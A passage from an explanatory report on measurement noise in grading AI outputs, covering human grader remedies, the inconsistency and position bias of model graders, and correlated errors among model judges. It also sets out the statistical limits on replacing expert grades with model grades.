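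Studies that did test it disagree. Dorner and Hardt describe a 2008 study in which several labels per example worked better when the labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study in which single labels on more examples worked better for modern language models. The best choice also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that a good label costs $1 and a poor one 10 cents. Buying only poor labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. Once a developer has enough examples, adding more helps little, and the remaining label errors become the main problem.

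### Which noise each remedy reaches

Extra graders reduce level, pattern and occasion noise, but they are expensive. Cheaper remedies each reach only part of the noise:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same graders for every deliverable | Level noise in the ranking | Pattern noise, and level noise in the scores themselves |
| Direct comparison of two deliverables | Level noise, and differences in how people use the scale | Differences in taste |
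| A rubric | Pattern noise about the points it covers | Disagreement about everything else |
| Adjudication (a third grader settles disagreements) | Pattern and occasion noise in disputed cases | Mistakes that the first two graders share |
| A second grading by the same person, months later | Occasion noise | That person's lasting severity and preferences |
| One model grader for everything | Level noise between graders | The model's own bias |

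Riley and colleagues strongly recommend that one person grade every system's output for the same input. A translator who is strict about style in legal texts will then be strict with all the systems. But this doesn't remove a grader's preference for one system's style. A grader who likes short reports will favour whichever system writes them, on every task, so a comparison still needs many graders even when each one grades both systems.

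They also tested adjusting the scores afterwards so that every grader has the same average and spread. This helped mainly when the study had other flaws, such as an uneven workload, so they recommend it only weakly. The adjustment can also do harm if one grader happened to receive worse deliverables, because it raises that grader's scores even though the work deserved low ones.

Rubrics and adjudication work best together. When two graders disagree, the third can record why, and if the same cause keeps coming up, the organisation can add a rule about it. The Thai bar examiners who disagreed about a missing citation needed only one such rule. But if a rubric rewards the wrong thing, it can create a shared error that makes graders agree more and be less accurate.

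### Model graders

A model grader can review thousands of deliverables for the cost of a few expert hours, but its verdict on the same work can change from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on a test of chatbot answers gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which leading model graders gave inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. Averaging several runs cheaply reduces this occasion noise.

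Consistency can also hide bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model graders and found that many with very repeatable verdicts were strongly influenced by the order of the two answers being compared. A model that always preferred the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless as a grader. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this problem. The well-known bias towards longer answers had almost disappeared in all 21 models. A model's rank among the graders could change by up to 14 places from one test to another, so a developer should check a model grader on the kind of work it will be grading.

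A model grader needs to be checked on AI-written work as well as human-written work. In *BenGER*, the model grader's marks for legal solutions were on average only 0.01 points below the human reviewers' marks. But one model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a test of whether it could replace a human expert on human-written solutions and failed it on AI-written ones. The correlation between its marks and the expert's for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on AI-written ones. The sample of reviewers was small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

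Using several different models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. The effective number of independent graders is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, and together they were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent graders. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine agreed on 319 and were wrong about 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong together. On all three sets of questions, the majority vote was at most a fraction of a point better than the best single model.

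Better models don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. A larger panel of leading models plus weaker ones with different errors was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

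Hossain and colleagues also show how a panel can make weak evidence look strong. Ten model graders voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but those votes still cover only 100 pairs. In up to 28% of their samples, the difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant when the votes were treated as independent, but not when the data were properly analyzed pair by pair. The same mistake is possible with human graders.

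Model graders are most useful in combination with experts. The model grades every deliverable, and experts grade a random sample of them. If the model accepts 70% of all deliverables, but its acceptance rate on the sample is 8 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 62%. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that the best share for experts to grade depends on their cost relative to the model's, and on the size of the model's errors relative to the variation in the experts' grades.

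Model grades can save only a limited number of expert hours. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even unlimited model grades can make a set of expert grades as informative as a set at most 1/(1 − r²) times as large, where r is the correlation between the model's grades and the experts'. With a correlation of 0.5, 60 expert reviews become as informative as 80 at most. They also prove that for pass-or-fail grades, this gain is at most a factor of two when the model grader is no more accurate at the task than the system it is grading. This is usually the case when a developer tests its best new system, so the 240 expert hours in the example could fall to 120 at best.

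A model grader needs this correction even if its rate of agreement with experts is high. A grader that agrees with them on 90% of deliverables can still put a system's pass rate 10 points too high or too low. If it overrates one system and underrates another, it can reverse the order of two systems whose pass rates are almost 20 points apart.
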